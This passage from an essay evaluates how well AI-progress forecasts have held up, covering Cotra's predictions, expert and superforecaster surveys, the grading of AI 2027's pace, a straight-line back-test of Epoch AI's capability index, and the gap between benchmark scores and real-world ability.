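The January post in Planned Obsolescence also predicted that the ECI would rise from 154 to 169 by the end of the year. At a steady pace it would have reached about 164 by early September, when GPT-6 Astra scored 167. The index had gained 13 points instead of about 10, which is about 130% of the predicted pace.

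Cotra also made predictions about ten particular tasks, giving AI an 80% chance of completing each of five easier ones by the end of the year and a 20% chance for each of five harder ones. The table shows her assessment on 13 August, made with a lot of help from two AI models.

| Field | Easier task (80%) | Harder task (20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon like a ten-year-old: done | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2: not done |
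| Logistics | Organise a child's party: unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests: not done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute video: close | Make a film of festival quality: not done |
| Designing games | Make a passable visual novel: probably done | Make an excellent text game: not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest Olympiad problem: done | Write a paper for a top journal: done "in spirit" |

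If her probabilities were right, about five of the ten tasks should be done by the end of the year. The August count is three or four, so she may turn out to be well calibrated even though she judged that milestones were arriving 30 to 50% faster than she had expected.

Her final Brier score will depend heavily on a few judgement calls. It will be 0.22 if the party and the video never happen and the mathematics paper counts as done, and 0.10 if both happen and the paper still counts. If both happen but the paper doesn't count, because AI found the proofs but couldn't explain them well enough for a journal, it will be 0.04.

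Scoring forecasts before their deadline also tends to make forecasters look too cautious. If AI does a task months early, reviewers can tell at once that a low probability was probably a mistake, but they can't tell that a high probability was a mistake until the deadline has passed. A review in August will therefore find more underestimates than overestimates even if the forecaster is perfectly calibrated.

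A fixed deadline can give a good forecast a bad score. If an AI first organises a child's party on 7 January 2027, just after the deadline, Cotra's 80% forecast scores 0.64, the same as if the party had happened ten years late. To avoid this, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) recommend in *Forecasting AI Progress* that forecasters build a probability curve over all dates. If Cotra had also given a 90% chance by the end of January, that part of her forecast would score 0.01.

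### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the institute's survey from 20 April to 11 May. In one question, respondents forecast the longest 80% time horizon that METR would report by the end of 2026. The longest so far was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public.

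On 8 May, METR reported an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. With the starting value as the baseline and the experts' median as the threshold,

P = (3.1 − 1.5) / (3.4 − 1.5) ≈ 0.84.

Eighteen days after the survey opened, 84% of the gain that experts expected by the end of December had been measured. The progress itself came earlier, since Anthropic had announced the model two weeks before the survey and METR needed time to test it. Still, the experts' median implied a gain of only 18 more minutes in almost eight months. If the horizon doubled every four months, it would be about 12 hours by the end of the year.

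The experts' median date for an 80% horizon of eight hours was 2030. Taken together with 3.4 hours at the end of 2026, this implies that the horizon will take at least two years to double once, although the best reported value had just doubled in a single update. (Medians of separate questions don't have to form one consistent forecast, but this is a very large slowdown to expect.)

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, superforecasters and experts who made predictions in 2022 did about equally well overall on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, so the forecasts above don't show that superforecasters are generally worse than experts. But the 38 questions covered climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics as well as AI.

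In a more recent review covering only AI, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress up to October. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, experts had done somewhat better, and the leaders of AI companies had been a little too optimistic. If a company leader said something would happen in six months, six to 18 months was a good guess. Todd counts his own March 2025 forecasts among those that were too slow. His review describes the direction of the errors but doesn't show whether people's intervals were wide enough.

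The wording of a question can change the forecast. In a 2019 survey about human-level machine intelligence, Zhang and colleagues asked some AI researchers for the probability of reaching it within a given number of years and others for the number of years at which the probability would reach a given level. The second group's timelines were 57% shorter. Since the two versions should give the same curve, at most one can be well calibrated. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, by titotal, makes a related criticism of a question put to the Institute's panel. The question asked what the panel would later believe about AI progress, which makes it possible to score, but respondents probably thought they were predicting the progress itself. The Institute corrected its description of the question and maintained that its main findings were unaffected.

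### Grading AI 2027

Forecasters sometimes publish a story instead of a set of probabilities. AI 2027, a scenario by Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues, describes AI taking over coding and then advancing to superintelligence during 2027. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said the timeline had been close to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. Comparing a single path with events can show whether progress is faster or slower than predicted, but not whether the forecasters were calibrated, because the path has no intervals.

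AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) therefore measures "pace". A pace of 100% means that reality is keeping up with the scenario, and 50% means that it is moving half as fast. This is another fraction of a distance closed, with the value at publication as the baseline and the predicted value as the threshold. For example, AI 2027 predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025. It reached 74.5%, so

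P = (74.5 − 72) / (85 − 72) ≈ 0.19.

As with time horizons, a quantity that grows by multiplication has one pace in plain units and another in doublings.

Lifland and Kokotajlo's overall figure was 65%, and different ways of averaging the categories gave 58 to 66%. They then used the overall figure to push back the scenario's dates. AI 2027 came out in April 2025, and its final surge of progress runs from the start to the end of 2027, which is 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing both numbers by 0.65 gives 32 and 51 months, so the surge would last from late 2027 to mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, they moved it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

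The 65% is an average across categories. Averaging all 15 predictions individually gives 75%, with a median of 84%. The individual average is higher because seven of the predictions concerned computing power, which was mostly on pace. For example, if the seven computing predictions were at 100% and the other eight, divided among four categories, were at 50%, the average prediction would be at 73% but the average category at only 60%. The graders preferred to average by category because they consider computing power less informative than direct measures of ability. That is reasonable, but somebody interested mainly in investment could just as reasonably use the average of individual predictions.

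A single category can also contain conflicting results. In a comment on Second Thoughts, one of the graders explained that an 80% figure a critic had quoted for revenue was an average of revenue, which was ahead of the scenario, and company valuations, which were behind it. The comparison with METR's time horizons also gave two results. Progress was at 104% of the pace of a typical path from the forecasters' model, but 66% of the pace on the graph they had originally published, which contained an error.

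The grade for "uplift", meaning how much AI speeds up AI research, was only 17%, mostly because of a problem with the baseline. Lifland and his colleagues wrote the scenario before METR published its trial in which programmers worked more slowly with AI tools, and they later concluded that they had set the starting value too high. AI Futures Project put uplift at the end of 2025 at about the level it had originally assumed for the start of that year. Suppose the assumed starting value was 1.3 and the forecast was 1.6, but the true starting value was 1.1 and uplift has now reached 1.35. Uplift has then grown by 0.25, which is 83% of the predicted gain of 0.3, but the grade is 17% because it counts only the 0.05 above the assumed baseline.

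In August 2026, AI Futures Project raised its estimate to between 70 and 90%, depending on which measures it used and how it averaged them. Some of the rise may come from changes to the list of predictions, from which the graders removed the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the one for SWE-bench Verified, which had done poorly, and the late-2025 predictions about computing power. They calculated that, at 75%, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027.

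Kokotajlo felt somewhat more confident because three other methods, using time horizons, uplift and revenue, gave similar dates. But all three rely on the same model, and for each forecast the same person chose the inputs to every method, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among three separate forecasters. AI Futures Project acknowledges that its members may have subconsciously favored inputs that confirmed their views.

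Kokotajlo moved his forecasts to later dates in 2025 and then back to earlier ones. At the start of 2026, his median for full automation of coding was 2029. After METR's November report on faster progress at Anthropic, he wrote that an intelligence explosion would probably happen "in 2027 after all", according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Anthropic had redacted the most important data in that report, so outsiders can't check how large a revision it justified. Changing a forecast isn't a sign of poor calibration, but a forecaster who can predict the direction of the next change should make that change now. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Zvi argues that many who shortened their timelines in November should have done so months earlier.

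### A back-test of a straight line

A back-test applies a forecasting method to old data and compares the result with what happened later. Epoch AI's capability index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024, when it stood at 127.6. Extending that line by 2.4 years gives a forecast for September 2026:

127.6 + 8 × 2.4 ≈ 147.

The observed value was 167. The index had gained about 39 points instead of 19. The forecast line doesn't reach 150, GPT-5's score, until early 2027, and OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, almost a year and a half before that. (Part of the acceleration may come from changes in the benchmarks, but a forecast of the index has to predict those as well.)

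An interval around the line would probably have failed too. Suppose the slope had a standard error of 1 point a year and individual scores varied around the line with a standard deviation of 2 points. The standard error of the forecast is then

√((2.4 × 1)² + 2²) ≈ 3.1 points,

and the 95% interval runs from about 141 to 153. For the interval to reach 167, the standard error of the slope would have to be about 4 points a year, half of the slope itself.

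The calculation allows for error in measuring the old slope but assumes that the slope will never change. More scores from before April 2024 would have made the estimate of the old slope more precise and the interval narrower, so the interval would have missed by even more. A calibrated interval must also allow for a change in speed. Starting from 167, the index would reach 197 after two more years at 15 points a year, 182 at half that speed, and 227 at double that speed. A series with perhaps one clear change in it provides no good way to estimate the probability of each case.

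The back-test is harsh because it starts where, in hindsight, the speed changed. A straight line starting from Cotra's January figures of 154 and 15.5 points a year was only 3 points too low by September. In its own comparison of curves, Epoch AI reduces the role of hindsight by fitting each curve to the data up to a certain date, testing it on later results, and then moving the date forward. It looks mainly at results within six months, and in that time a line rising 8 points a year falls only about 4 points behind a true rate of 16. A method can therefore do well on this test and still be badly wrong about a parity date several years away. Several accelerating curves also did well on each measure of progress, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate.

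The model behind AI 2027 gave a median of December 2028 for a superhuman coder. Lifland used his judgement to move his own median to 2030, in case the model contained mistakes nobody had found. In August 2026 he considered 2030 the better estimate.

### From the score to the ability

A well-calibrated forecast of a benchmark score gives the right probability that models will pass a threshold on that benchmark. It doesn't give the probability that they will be able to do the work the benchmark represents. Suppose a forecaster is right that there is an 80% chance of models passing a programming test by the end of next year. If a model that passes has a 60% chance of being able to do a programmer's job, and a model that fails has a 10% chance, then the chance of an AI that can do the job is

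0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.50.

If the 60% should really be 20%, the answer falls to 0.18. No number of correct forecasts about the test would reveal the mistake.

RE-Bench shows how this could happen. The AI Digest's respondents predicted its score almost perfectly, but Epoch AI points out that its tasks are clean and give quick feedback, unlike research that involves millions of lines of code and many jobs at once. Naam calls some of the AI forecasters' predictions "stunningly accurate" but argues that their charts greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real research.

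Revenue reflects real use more closely than benchmarks do, and the respondents' revenue forecasts were far too low. Customers evidently found AI much more useful than the respondents had expected, although revenue doesn't show which jobs a model can do without help.

The same benchmark result can also fit very different views about when AGI will arrive. Epoch AI notes that Lifland and Erdil expect AGI at different times largely because they disagree about how much benchmarks reveal about it. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 and people who expected them later did about equally well on the benchmark questions, with no statistically significant difference. If both groups predict the same scores, we can't tell from the scores which group is right about when human-level machines will arrive.
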